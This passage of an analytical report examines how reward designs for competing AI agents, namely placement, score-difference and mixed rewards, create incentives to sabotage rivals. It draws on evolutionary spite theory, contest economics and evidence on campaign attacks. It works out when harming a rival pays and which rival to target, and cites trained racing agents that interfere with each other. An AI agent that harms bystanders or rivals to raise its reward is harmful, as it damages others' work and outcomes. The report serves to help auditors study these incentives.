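In a population of four this is −1/3, whatever *Q* is. Selection then favours an attack that reduces the attacker's fitness by *c* and the victim's by *h* when *h*/(*N* − 1) exceeds *c*. An agent with a score-difference reward would use the same test to decide whether to give up *c* of its own points to take *h* from a rival. Patel and colleagues cite Hamilton's 1971 follow-up paper and later work by Grafen for the resulting prediction that small populations could evolve indiscriminate spite.

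Knowlton and Parker (1979), in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, studied animals that keep others out by holding more territory than they need. They found that this behaviour can persist once it is common, but there will be little of it in a large population. In the version that Patel and colleagues analyse, the stable territory size is 1/(*aN*), where *N* is the population size and *a* is the fitness an animal loses for each extra unit of territory, so doubling the population halves the territory.

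Patel and colleagues get the same territory size but deny that the behaviour is spiteful. When only a fixed number of young can survive, a victim's loss leaves more room for everyone else's young, including the attacker's. The test above leaves this benefit out of *c* and counts it as part of relatedness. Patel and colleagues instead count it as a gain to the attacker, which makes the attacker's relatedness to a random victim zero. Indiscriminate harm then evolves only if the attacker ends up with more surviving young, so the harm is selfish rather than spiteful.

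I find this argument persuasive, and it applies to trained agents too. An agent that harms a bystander to improve its placement raises its own reward, so calling it spiteful would be misleading. It also follows that the split into two effects depends on what we call the score. If the score is the number of young born, the attacker benefits through the comparison, but if it is the number that survive, the same benefit is an own-score effect.

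Foster and colleagues list several apparently spiteful acts that Hamilton classed as selfish. Male bowerbirds wreck other males' bowers, which reduces their competitors' breeding success. Some mosquito larvae kill nearby larvae without eating them just before turning into pupae. A pupa is helpless, so the killer is removing animals that might eat it. An auditor would therefore call the killing an own-score effect.

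### Schaffer and relative payoffs

*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) derives the same weight without using genetic relatedness. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses it. The standard theory assumes an infinite population, where one player cannot affect the average success of the rest. Schaffer showed that in a finite population, a player using a stable strategy acts to raise its own payoff and lower its competitors' payoffs, and does more to lower theirs as the population shrinks.

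In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, Ireland (2006) states that a strategy is stable if a single player who switches to another never earns more than the average of the others. The switcher's payoff minus that average is a score-difference reward in which each of the *N* − 1 others has a weight of 1/(*N* − 1). Selection favours whoever does better than the rest, even if everyone ends up worse off.

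In Ireland's example, four players each earn 2. One of them changes strategy and earns −1, while its opponent drops to −10 and the other two still earn 2. The other three now average −2, so the new strategy is ahead and can spread, even though the player who adopted it earns 3 less than before. Ireland doubts that firms would behave this way, since a profitable firm has little reason to copy a bankrupt one. He therefore also studies a version in which a new strategy can spread only if the player using it survives.

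Stable strategies of this kind don't always exist. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) proves that a finite symmetric two-player game has one unless the corresponding game of payoff differences is a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors.

In *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) calculate how much harder players compete when relative payoffs matter. Their contestants spend effort to raise their chance of winning a single prize, and the stable level of effort is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the level in a Nash equilibrium. This is because whatever a player adds to its own expected prize comes out of its rivals', so each unit gained counts as 1 + 1/(*n* − 1), or *n*/(*n* − 1), units of relative payoff. With four players, a prize worth 1 and chances proportional to effort, each spends 1/4 instead of the Nash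 level of 3/16, so together they spend the whole prize.

Ireland also distinguishes the players in a contest from the population they are compared with under selection. If four players meet in each game but the population has 100 members, each opponent's weight is 1/99 instead of 1/3. A designer could copy this by subtracting the average score of all the players in 25 separate games from each player's score. Taking a point from an opponent would then be worth about a thirtieth as much.

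Schaffer's result implies that selection can favor harming rivals even when agents are rewarded for their absolute scores. If a designer trains several agents in the same game and keeps the highest scorer, an agent that lowers the others' scores is more likely to be selected. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two drones against each other and kept the one with the greater total reward. A single choice between two agents has little effect, but many rounds of selection could restore the incentive to harm rivals that the designer had removed from the reward. An auditor should ask how the developers chose the final agent as well as how they rewarded it.

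### Rewards that mix types

Designers often add several rewards together. Let the weights be α on the agent's own score, β on the score difference and γ on linear placement. If an agent takes *h* points from a bystander, and *q* is the order-change probability, the harm is worth

(β*h* + γ*q*)/(*n* − 1).

Raising α, the weight on an agent's own score, makes the agent's own points more valuable relative to harming a rival, but does not change how much it gains from that harm.

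With β = 1 and γ = 100 in the contest of four, taking 5 points off Ben's score is worth 5.74 to Ann, compared with 6.12 for Cal's and 3.01 for Dee's. Cal is still Ann's best target, but harming Dee is now worth about half as much as harming Cal, up from less than a third under placement alone. Even if Dee were certain to finish last, taking 5 points off her score would be worth 1.67.

The Formula 1 agents in *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* race in pairs. An agent's reward for each lap is minus its time gap to its rival, and it gets a fixed bonus for finishing ahead. The paper describes this reward as a balance between cumulative race time and winning, but neither part depends only on the agent's own time. The race-time objective comes from an earlier stage of training, which produced a policy that minimises race time. The researchers then froze that policy and trained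 a second module to adjust its decisions in response to the rival.

A second that the rival loses stays in the gap for the rest of the race, so with *L* laps still to count, costing the rival *h* seconds is worth

*hL* + (win bonus) × (order-change probability).

In a race of 50 laps, a second the rival loses on the first lap adds 50 to the agent's reward before any bonus, while a second it loses on the last lap adds 1. A second the agent gains on the same lap adds the same amount. The gap still affects the reward after the result is certain, when the bonus no longer matters. In one race, an agent had secured the lead before its rival's final pit stop, and it won by 12.82 seconds. Each further second the rival lost still raised the agent's reward.

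The researchers rejected a reward for winning alone partly because it led agents to concentrate on interfering with each other. Their replacement still rewards interference, since an agent earns as much by delaying its rival a second as by gaining a second itself. Except in ties, the two agents' rewards always add up to the win bonus, so one can gain only at the other's expense, although the researchers describe the game as non-zero-sum. The paper reports no measurements of interference under either reward. If the new reward did reduce interference, the likelier reasons are that it gives feedback on every lap and that the agents started from a policy trained for speed.

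Pasumarti and colleagues trained drones with a reward closer to placement. A drone receives 5 for passing a gate, or 10 if it is leading, and another 50 for completing a lap in the lead. On a track with six gates, a drone that trails for a whole lap earns 30, while one that leads earns 110. Knocking out the leader at the start of a lap is worth 80 to a drone that would otherwise have trailed for the whole lap. A drone that was certain to lead anyway gains nothing from knocking out a rival. Pasumarti and colleagues report that blocking and overtaking emerged without a specific reward for either.

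For comparison, they also trained drones on their own progress plus an overtaking reward equal to the change in their lead over the rival. The overtaking reward applies only while the rival is less than 10 metres ahead or less than 5 metres behind. Within that range, a drone gets the same overtaking reward for gaining a metre by holding the rival back as by flying faster. A cut-off like this is one way to stop a score-difference reward from giving an agent a reason to harm rivals who are already far behind.

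Other mixtures reward harm directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fighting game in which the training reward adds the damage an agent inflicts and subtracts the damage it receives, each with its own weight, plus a bonus for winning or a penalty for losing. The user can make the agent more or less aggressive by changing the weights. With equal weights, the damage part is a score difference between two players. If the weight on inflicted damage is zero, the agent still has a reason to attack, because a weakened opponent does less damage and is easier to beat.

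## When harming a rival pays better than improving one's own score

An agent that attacks a rival uses time it could have used to raise its own score. Whether it attacks depends on what it would gain and lose from each option. It also depends on the other players, who may harm the rival themselves or retaliate against the agent.

### Gaining points and taking points

A player's place depends only on how her score compares with each rival's. If Ann gains 5 points, her score rises by 5 relative to every rival's. The same happens if every rival loses 5 points instead. The two changes are therefore worth the same to her under any placement reward or score-difference reward.

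In the contest of four with normal noise, Ann gains 0.0986 under the linear reward by taking 5 points from each of her three rivals, so she gains the same by adding 5 points to her own score. She gains 0.0445 by taking 5 points from Cal alone.

Huang and colleagues prove for three players that the marginal effect of work on a contestant's chance of finishing first equals the sum of the marginal effects of sabotaging each opponent (equation A.2). The same relation holds for the chance of finishing last (equation A.4). These two chances determine the expected prize, so the relation also holds for the expected prize, whatever the three prizes are.

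For larger changes, gaining points is still worth as much as taking the same number from every rival at once. But the values of harming each rival separately add up to that amount only under the linear reward. The next table uses the earlier example, where Ann always scores 50 and her rivals' scores vary.

| | Linear | Winner-take-all | Last-place penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gains one point | 0.0318 | 0.0372 | 0.0084 |
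| Her best target loses one point | 0.0133 (Cal) | 0.0176 (Ben) | 0.0049 (Dee) |
| Second row as a share of the first | 42% | 47% | 58% |

Under winner-take-all, the three separate harms add up to only 0.0352, because harms reinforce each other when combined. Under the last-place penalty, harms partly cancel when combined, so the separate harms add up to 0.0093, more than the value of one more point on Ann's own score.

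### The break-even cost

The last row of the table gives the break-even effort for harming a rival, as a percentage of the effort Ann would need to gain the same number of points herself. Under the linear reward, taking a point from Cal is better for Ann than earning one only if it takes less than 42% as much effort. In the normal-noise example, the break-even effort for taking 5 points is 45% for Cal, 41% for Ben and 14% for Dee. Harming one rival can never be worth more to Ann than gaining the same number of points, so it is the better choice only when it takes less effort.

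Suppose Ann collects a coin every ten seconds, so five coins take her 50 seconds. An attack that makes Cal lose five coins is then a better use of her time than collecting coins if it takes less than about 23 seconds.

A player might need several minutes to collect 48 coins but only a few seconds to eliminate the rival who would have collected them. In the normal-noise example, eliminating Ben is worth as much to Ann as about 14 coins of her own, while eliminating Cal is worth about 8 and Dee about 1.

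How much Ann can give up to harm a rival and still break even also changes during a contest. With twice the noise, taking 5 points from Cal is worth 37% as much as gaining 5. With a quarter of the time left, it is worth 58% as much, because the comparison with Dee is almost settled. If no coins remain within Ann's reach, she can't improve her own score, so she gives up nothing by attacking.

An agent has to choose between harming a rival and improving its own score only if they compete for the same time or resources. If attacking uses neither and carries no penalty, Ann should attack and collect coins as well. If attacking reduces her reward by a fixed amount, such as a penalty for firing a weapon, she gains from taking 5 points from Cal whenever the penalty is below 0.0445. An auditor should therefore find out what an agent gives up by attacking before concluding that a good collector has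 no reason to attack.

An attack can hit several rivals at once, for example by blocking the only bridge to a coin field or corrupting a file that every other player needs. An attack that takes 5 points from both Ben and Cal has a break-even cost of 86%, and one that also takes 5 from Dee has a break-even cost of 100%.

### How the number of players matters

Suppose all players are equally good and the agent can eliminate one rival at the start. Under the linear reward, that rival had an even chance of finishing ahead of the agent, so eliminating it is worth 1/(2(*n* − 1)). Under winner-take-all, the agent's chance of winning rises from 1/*n* to 1/(*n* − 1), a gain of 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)). Under the last-place penalty, the agent's chance of coming last falls from 1/*n* to zero, a gain of 1/*n*.

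| Players | Linear | Winner-take-all | Last-place penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |
| 16 | 0.0333 | 0.0042 | 0.0625 |
| 100 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

If the designer scales the linear prizes to add up to 1, an elimination is worth the same under the linear reward as under winner-take-all. Without this scaling, the linear prizes add up to *n*/2, so with 100 players, both the total reward and the value of an elimination are 50 times as large as under winner-take-all.

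The same is true of any schedule whose last prize is zero. Let the prizes add up to *V*. Before the elimination, each of the *n* players expects *V*/*n*. Afterwards the eliminated player receives nothing and the others expect *V*/(*n* − 1) each. The gain is

*V*/(*n* − 1) − *V*/*n* = *V*/(*n*(*n* − 1)),

however the designer divides *V* among the places above last.

A designer might instead want to set a single prize so that a small improvement is worth as much as it is under the linear reward. If every player's noise is normal with the same spread, the prize would have to be about 1.10 with 4 players, 2.56 with 16 and 11.2 with 100. Eliminating one rival would then be worth 0.091, 0.011 and 0.0011, respectively. With 100 players, an elimination is worth about 4.4 times as much under the linear reward.

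So the linear reward makes elimination worth 50 times as much if the designer fixes the top prize, 4.4 times as much if the designer fixes the reward for improvement, and the same if the designer fixes the total. Anyone who claims that one schedule encourages more harm than another needs to say which of the three is fixed.

The table gives the value of a single elimination, but a larger contest has more rivals to eliminate. Under the linear reward, eliminating every rival raises the agent's expected reward from 1/2 to 1, regardless of the number of players. If each elimination carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent gains by eliminating rivals in contests of up to 50 players.

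When the winner takes the whole prize of 1, eliminating one rival is worth the cost only in contests with up to 10 players. With 16 players, eliminating one rival loses money, but eliminating all 15 raises the chance of winning from 1/16 to 1 and costs 0.15 in total.

### Letting someone else do the harm

When Ann takes 5 points from Cal in the normal-noise example, Ben and Dee gain too. Ann's expected reward rises by 0.0445, Ben's by 0.0278 and Dee's by 0.0258, because each is now more likely to beat Cal. Only Ann gives up anything to harm Cal. Linear rewards always add up to the same total, so the three gains together equal Cal's loss.

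Chowdhury and Gürtler describe sabotage as a public good for everyone except the victim, meaning that the other players all benefit from it whether or not they help carry it out. Each of them would therefore prefer to free-ride by leaving the sabotage to somebody else.

Suppose four equally good players have a linear reward, and Ben is the only one within reach of an attack. Eliminating him is worth 0.167 to each of the others, but the attacker loses 0.10 by attacking. Ann therefore gains 0.067 if she eliminates him herself and 0.167 if Cal or Dee does it. In the equilibrium where all three follow the same strategy, each attacks 23% of the time, and at least one of them attacks 54% of the time. If the attacker would lose 0.20 instead, nobody attacks, even though eliminating Ben would be worth 0.5 to the three of them combined.

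Free-riding therefore protects victims only when the potential attackers act separately. If Ann, Cal and Dee are copies of one agent and their developer rewards each for the total of their placements, each copy counts the whole 0.5 as its own gain and would accept a loss of up to 0.5 to eliminate Ben. An auditor should check both how many agents there are and whether they share a reward.

Free-riding also matters only if someone else might harm the rival. If Ann knows that Cal and Dee will leave Ben alone, she compares her gain of 0.167 from harming him with what she would give up to do it, and the benefit to Cal and Dee doesn't affect her decision.

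### Does a larger contest discourage sabotage?

*Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) studies lobbying in which groups can spend resources to improve their own performance or to damage particular rivals. Damaging one rival also benefits the other contestants, so Konrad concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, more likely when there are few contestants. He also found that the possibility of sabotage may increase spending on ordinary lobbying.

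Amegashie explains that a contestant who improves its own performance keeps the whole benefit, while the benefit of weakening one rival is spread over everyone else. Adding contestants normally raises the total effort in a contest. When sabotage is possible, it may not, because a larger field also discourages sabotage. In his own model, where sabotage makes it harder for a rival to compete, he likewise finds that nobody sabotages once there are enough contestants.

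Konrad's contest has a single winner, but his central comparison also applies to the linear reward. Gaining a point is worth as much as taking one from each of the *n* − 1 rivals. If the rivals are interchangeable, taking a point from one of them is worth 1/(*n* − 1) as much as gaining one, which is a third with 4 players and about 1% with 100.

Münster derives the same fraction for a single prize when everyone has an equal chance of winning. In an example where the costs of work and sabotage both rise with the square of the amount, each contestant's total sabotage is 1/(*n* − 1) times its work, which is a third with four contestants and a ninth with ten. Adding contestants never eliminates sabotage in this example, because the first small amount costs almost nothing. If even that first amount has a substantial cost, sabotage can fall to zero when there are enough contestants.

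A large field discourages attacks less under the linear reward if the top prize stays at 1. The value of eliminating a rival then falls roughly inversely with the number of players, rather than with the square of that number. A designer relying on this effect would need a much larger field than Konrad's single-prize setting suggests.

Harming a rival can be worth as much as improving one's own score even when there are many players. Suppose 100 players are near the end of a contest, and Ben is the only one who could still change places with Ann. Taking a point from him is then worth exactly as much to her as gaining one herself, as it would be in a two-player contest. Both are worth little, since one place is worth only 1/99.

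Konrad's argument also assumes that each attack hits a particular rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which sabotage reduced every opponent's output, and the number of contestants did not affect how much people sabotaged. The identity predicts this, because an attack on every opponent is worth as much as self-improvement however many contestants there are.

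Adding rivals whom the agent cannot harm is more reliable. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Chen in which a firm also considers outside candidates for a promotion. Employees can outperform an outsider but cannot sabotage one, so they work more and sabotage less. Comparing agents with players in other games, as in the earlier score-difference example, has a similar effect under a placement reward. If Ann's reward compares her with 99 equally good players, 3 on her map and 96 elsewhere, an attack that takes a point from each of the 3 is worth about 3% as much as gaining a point.

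### Detection and retaliation

The chance of getting caught reduces an agent's expected gain from harming a rival. Suppose the designer puts any attacker who gets caught in last place. In the normal-noise example, taking 5 points from Cal raises Ann's expected reward from 0.572 to 0.617 if she isn't caught, so she gains from the attack only if her chance of getting caught is below 7%. Eliminating Ben raises it to 0.826, so she gains from that attack if the chance is below 31%.

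Disqualification deters Dee much less, because she expects only 0.066 and so has little to lose. Eliminating Ben would raise this to 0.393, so she gains from attacking him unless her chance of getting caught exceeds 83%. If the designer catches 31% of attackers, deterring Dee would take a penalty of about 0.67 on top of last place.

Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss a model of cheating in which passing a cheat's prize on to other contestants reduces wrongdoing. Contestants who follow the rules may inherit a better prize, a chance they risk losing if they cheat. Ranking a caught attacker last passes on the prize automatically, since everyone who finished behind the attacker moves up. It also gives players a reason to make false accusations, which are another kind of harm.

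Victims can also retaliate. Suppose Cal responds to Ann's attack by lowering her score by 5 points. The difference between their scores is the same as before her attack, but both have lost ground to Ben and Dee. Ann ends up 0.0537 worse off than if she had left Cal alone. So attacking benefits her on average only if the chance that he retaliates is below about 45%.

Victims can retaliate only if they know who attacked them and have a chance to respond. Amegashie reports an experiment in which people sabotaged each other less when the experimenters revealed the saboteur's identity. In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (Vandegrift and Yavas, 2010), people who faced the same opponent repeatedly chose sabotage less often than people who kept changing opponents, but those who did choose it sabotaged more. Chowdhury and Gürtler warn that if players can retaliate against retaliation,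 the destruction may escalate.

The threat of retaliation can even increase the harm an agent does. The agent may prefer to eliminate a rival outright rather than lower its score by 5 points, because an eliminated rival cannot strike back. If the agent's training consists of single games against unfamiliar opponents, it also has no reason to consider what a victim might do in the next game.

### Holding back to avoid attack

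The threat of harm can discourage strong players from competing. In Münster's single-prize contest, sabotage evens out the chances of winning, so more able contestants can end up worse off. Suppose *x* units of work cost α*x*²/2, where a lower α means greater ability. A contestant with half the α of another does twice as much work, at twice the total cost, but has no better chance of winning. The most able may therefore stay out, and the contest then selects one of the least able. If costs rise steeply enough with work, ability becomes an advantage again.

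An agent usually cannot refuse to enter a game, but it can avoid taking the lead. In *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, Gürtler and Münster (2009) analyse three players who compete over two rounds for a single prize. In each round, a player can move one step forward for free, and can also pay less than 1/18 of the prize to push one rival back a step. Everyone sees the positions between rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins, and a random draw settles ties.

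If one player moves forward alone in the first round, both rivals push that player back in the second. The early leader is then certain to lose, and each rival wins half the time. If all three stay level, each wins a third of the time. So in one equilibrium, nobody moves forward in the first round, even though moving is free. A three-step lead would be safe, because two rivals cannot undo it, but no player can build one in a single round.

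The model has another equilibrium, in which everyone moves forward in the first round. Gürtler and Münster consider it less plausible because it fails if players always attack whoever is ahead. Their result therefore shows only that strong players may hold back. An auditor who sees a capable agent making little effort in the middle of the ranking should still ask whether its rivals would attack it if it took the lead.

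Attacking early doesn't help the attacker in this model either. If one player pushes another back in the first round, the two players left level at the front become the targets in the second. The player behind them then wins half the time, and the two in front each win only a quarter of the time.

With linear prizes of 1, 1/2 and 0, the last round has different equilibria. In one of them, both rivals still attack a sole leader, who attacks one of them at random to avoid finishing last alone. The leader expects 1/4 before costs but would expect 1/2 by staying level, so players still have a reason not to move ahead alone.

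But an early attack can now be worthwhile. If one player has already pushed another back a step, the last round has an equilibrium in which everyone attacks a randomly chosen rival. The two front-runners then expect 5/8 each before costs, and the player behind them expects 1/4. Attacking early raises a player's expected reward by 1/8 and requires one extra attack, which costs less than 1/18. Under the single prize, the front-runners leave the weakest player alone in the last round because each needs to beat the other to win. Under the linear reward, they may attack the weakest player too, because keeping it behind is worth as much as getting past the other front-runner.

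## Whom people harm in real and experimental contests

A contestant competing for a single prize should attack the rival most likely to win it. When prizes fall by the same amount from each place to the next, a contestant who can take only a few points from a rival should usually attack the one nearest in score. Much of the evidence on whom people attack comes from elections, where there is one office to win, attacks are public, and the vote count ranks every candidate.

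### Attacks in Brazilian mayoral races

Brazilian law gives a candidate who suffers a slanderous, defamatory or false accusation the right to reply in the same medium at the attacker's expense. A local judge must rule within 72 hours. Nakaguma and Souza (2022), in *Electoral Campaign Attacks*, collected lawsuits claiming this right from the 2012 and 2016 municipal elections in all but three states. They treated each lawsuit as evidence that the defendant had attacked the plaintiff, and used this to identify who attacked whom in 10,461 races for mayor. Those races contain 69,252 ordered pairs of a possible attacker and target, and an attack occurred in 2.6% of them.

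Most municipalities hold one round of voting and the candidate with the most votes wins, so the contest is winner-take-all. The next table covers about 1,600 of these races, in which three candidates each won at least 15% of the vote. It gives the percentage of races in which each candidate attacked each opponent.

| Attacker's final place | Attacked first | Attacked second | Attacked third |
|---|---|---|---|
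| First | | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Second | 5.2% | | 1.4% |
| Third | 3.1% | 1.6% | |

Candidates in all three places attacked the stronger of their two opponents more often than the weaker, as Skaperdas and Grofman predicted. The pattern remains when Nakaguma and Souza control for campaign spending, incumbency, party and differences between municipalities.

The third-placed candidate's choice of target is the most informative, because it should depend on the gaps between prizes. Suppose three candidates expect 45, 35 and 20 points of support, each with independent normal noise and a standard deviation of 10. Under a winner-take-all reward, the third candidate gains 0.0025 by taking one point from the leader and 0.0012 by taking it from the second. Under the linear placement reward, which has equal gaps between prizes, it gains 0.0030 by taking the point from the leader and 0.0080 by taking it from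 the second. Each of the other two candidates would choose the same target under either reward. In Brazil, third-placed candidates attacked the leader about twice as often as they attacked the runner-up, which fits the winner-take-all reward and not the linear one.

An attack may take more votes from a popular candidate, who has more supporters to lose, but this would not explain the choice in the example. Under the linear reward, an attack that removes 10% of its target's support would still be worth nearly twice as much against the second candidate as against the leader.

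The lawsuits are an imperfect record because they include an attack only if the victim sued, and leaders may have more money or more reason to sue. Nakaguma and Souza also rank candidates by the final result, which the attacks may have changed. In 78 races with early opinion polls, however, voting intentions correlated with final vote shares at 0.87.

Nakaguma and Souza also conclude that the runner-up is the most aggressive candidate. The difference is clear in races between two serious candidates, where the runner-up attacks in 6.7% of races and the winner in 5.4%. It is less clear in races with three. The gap between 5.2% and 4.5% in the table could easily be chance (p = 0.36), and the leader's attack rates across both targets add up to slightly more than the runner-up's.

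Strong candidates may attract attacks for reasons other than their strength. To account for this, Nakaguma and Souza compared candidates who barely finished second in one election with candidates who barely finished third. Finishing second raised a candidate's chance of winning the next election by 6.6 percentage points and the chance of being attacked in it by 2 points, compared with a base rate of 1.2%. They found no such difference between candidates who barely finished third and those who barely finished fourth.

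Some of that effect is mechanical, because close runners-up were 11.6 points more likely to run again, and candidates who stay out of a race rarely attract attacks. Nakaguma and Souza therefore estimated a lower bound on the effect for candidates who would run again either way. The bound is 3.7 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

### When the top two advance

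Brazilian municipalities with more than 200,000 registered voters elect their mayors in two rounds, and the top two candidates from the first round can meet in a run-off. The prize in the first round is a place in the run-off, so the prize gap that matters most is between second and third place, not first and second. Nakaguma and Souza compared municipalities just below the voter threshold with those just above it. Of the evidence in this area, their comparison comes closest to an experiment that changes only the prize gaps.

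The table gives the estimated chance that a candidate attacked a given opponent among the top three.

| Attacker's place | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| Second | 14.1% | 32.8% |
| Third | 9.5% | 38.8% |

The rate at which the second- and third-placed candidates attacked each other rose from 5.2% to 28.8%. These two are competing for the last spot in the run-off, so the prize-gap rule predicts that they will attack each other. The leader, who is more likely to be safe already, barely changed behaviour.

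The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. The estimate for attacks between second and third place comes from about 81 races. The increase for third-placed attackers is 29.3 points with a standard error of 14.7, and the main estimate for second-placed attackers is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Turnout, the number of candidates and campaign spending did not jump at the threshold, so they are less likely to have caused the change.

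If only three candidates have a chance, a prize for the top two is the same as a penalty for last place, and the leader should prefer to attack the third candidate rather than the second. Attacks between first and third place rose by 13.5 points, but with a standard error of 16.5, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether leaders did this.

### More candidates, fewer attacks

When a third candidate enters a race, an attacker has to share the benefit of weakening an opponent with the other rival. Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, looked for this effect in US primaries for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives. The number of candidates varies in primaries, while general elections mostly have two. They matched 343 primaries from 2002, 2004 and 2008 with television advertising records and analysed about 635,000 airings.

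The researchers counted a candidate as viable if the candidate won at least 10% of the vote, and an advertisement as negative if it attacked an opponent at all. On average, 29% of advertisements were negative. The share was 23 percentage points higher in races with two viable candidates than in races with more. Advertisements that only attacked opponents almost disappeared in races with five or more. The difference between two-candidate and larger races persisted after controlling for incumbency, the closeness of the race and the state, but it shrank to about 10 points when the researchers matched similar races.

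Besides the shared benefit, another possible explanation is that a candidate who attacks in a crowded primary may make more enemies within the party, so everyone may keep to an unspoken truce. If that were the only reason for restraint, it should end once somebody attacks. But Gandhi and colleagues found that after the first negative advertisement in a two-candidate race, the opponent responded with one 51% of the time, while in three-candidate races at least one of the other two did so only 21% of the time.

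The advertising records do not identify the target of each attack, so they cannot show whom candidates prefer to harm. They also cannot distinguish one placement reward from another, because adding interchangeable rivals makes attacks less attractive relative to self-promotion under every placement reward.

The Brazilian figures are less clear on this point. A candidate with one opponent attacked that opponent in 5.4% of cases. With two opponents, the rate was 2.8% for each, or 5.6% in total, so candidates did not attack less overall. But attacks are more common in large municipalities, which also tend to have more candidates, so this comparison may hide a real decline.

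Nakaguma and Souza avoid part of the problem by comparing races that all have at least three candidates. For each extra 10 points of support for the third-placed candidate, the runner-up's attacks on the leader fell by 2.3 percentage points. The leader's attacks on the runner-up fell by less, and that change could be due to chance.

In *Positive spillovers from negative campaigning*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023) measured how much a candidate gains when one rival attacks another. They ran an experiment during a 2015 mayoral race in an Italian town with 55 electoral precincts. One challenger's volunteers went door to door with a positive message in a randomly chosen third of the precincts, criticised the incumbent in another third, and did not canvass in the rest. Bocconi University's *Political mudslingers hurt themselves* reports that the attack raised the other main challenger's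 vote share by 3.7 percentage points, or about 13% of that candidate's average share.

The researchers then showed videos of fictitious candidates to 2,971 people. *Election campaigns* (2021), a summary of the research, gives the vote shares for the two challengers.

| What the first challenger did | First challenger | Uninvolved challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned positively | 29.4% | 35.9% |
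| Attacked the incumbent in a neutral tone | 17.0% | 53.0% |
| Attacked the incumbent aggressively | 14.9% | 54.4% |

Galasso and colleagues found that the attack had no effect on the incumbent in this second experiment. Participants thought less of the attacker, judging them less cooperative and more extreme. The uninvolved challenger therefore gained mainly because the attacker lost support, whereas in the theory of free-riding the victim loses it. The researchers chose the target in both experiments, so neither shows whom a candidate would have chosen to attack.

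### Do people always harm the ablest?

Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that saboteurs usually target their ablest rivals. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the laboratory contests in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013). Each contest had three people, so a saboteur could choose between two targets. Players who were ahead at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than the others. People worked less in the early rounds when they could expect leaders to be sabotaged, and they worked more when the experimenters hid the interim standings.

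These results agree with Gürtler and Münster's two-round model, but they don't distinguish a single prize from equal gaps, because rivals in that model may attack a sole leader under either. A position with two players tied for the lead and a third behind would better distinguish the two reward schemes, since the leaders may attack the third player under equal gaps but not under a single prize.

Much of the other evidence comes from contests between two sides. Balafoutas and colleagues studied judo world championships, treating penalties for illegal defensive tactics as sabotage. They found that lower-ranked fighters used these tactics more and that higher-ranked fighters faced them more. Deutscher and colleagues found a similar pattern in German professional football. In the laboratory, Vandegrift and Yavas found that better players suffered more sabotage from their single opponent.

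A judo fighter has only one opponent to foul, so these studies measure how much people sabotage opponents of different ability, not which of several rivals they choose. With two players, winner-take-all, the last-place penalty and the linear reward are also identical. The elections and three-person contests offer a choice of target, but mostly under a single prize. The finding that people harm the ablest rivals most therefore may not hold when the gaps between prizes are equal. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Yumoto's theoretical prediction that contestants will target weak players when only last place earns less.

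Other findings in the survey support the general account but don't show which rivals people harm. Brown and Chowdhury found that jockeys in British horse racing interfered with other horses more often in handicap races, where organisers give better horses more weight to carry to make the race more even. In Spanish football, players were less likely to be sent off when one team had a large lead. Both results fit the prediction that small harms are worth most when the contestants are likely to finish close together.

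People also respond to the size of the prize gap. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that Spanish football teams committed more fouls after the reward for a win rose from two league points to three, while a draw still earned one. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory study of repeated contests, found more effort and more sabotage when the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay was larger. Participants sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage", which suggests that some people hold back for moral reasons. An agent without those moral reasons could do more harm than people do under the same prizes.

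### Harm for rank alone

People sometimes harm others to improve their rank even when rank earns them nothing. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) paid every participant 10 units of experimental money (one euro) per period, regardless of performance. Participants worked in new groups of three in each of ten periods and had up to two minutes per period to decode numbers into letters. The researchers made the task deliberately dull and left magazines in each cubicle for anyone who preferred to read.

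The experiment had four main treatments:

- In the baseline, people saw only their own performance.
- In the ranking treatment, they also saw how the other two had done.
- In the sabotage treatment, they saw the ranking and could pay to reduce the others' performance.
- In the redemption treatment, they saw the ranking and could pay to inflate their own performance, at half a unit of money for each unit of output.

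In some sessions the screen also showed a gold medal to the best performer and a donkey hat to the worst.

People worked harder when they knew they would see the ranking. Some then paid to sabotage others or to inflate their own results, although either choice could only reduce their earnings. An earlier version of the paper, *Competitive Preferences and Status as an Incentive* (2011), describes some of the sums as substantial. Performance fell sharply when sabotage was possible, partly because of the damage itself and partly because people worked less. Participants were less likely to sabotage people from their own school than people from other schools.

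Concern for rank may not explain all the damage. In other experiments that Charness and colleagues cite, up to 40% of people destroyed someone else's money for no conventional reason. The redemption treatment is better evidence that people care about rank, because paying to inflate one's own score destroys nothing that belongs to anyone else.

This experiment also comes closer than the elections to a contest with equal gaps. If a participant cared as much about moving from third to second as about moving from second to first, the three places would be worth 1, 1/2 and 0 on a suitable scale, as in the linear placement reward. But people may care mostly about winning the medal, or mostly about avoiding the hat. Nakaguma and Souza list the experiment among those in which abler people suffered more attacks. We can't tell whether that result contradicts the prediction for equal gaps without knowing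 how participants valued second place.

### Contests with equal or nearly equal gaps

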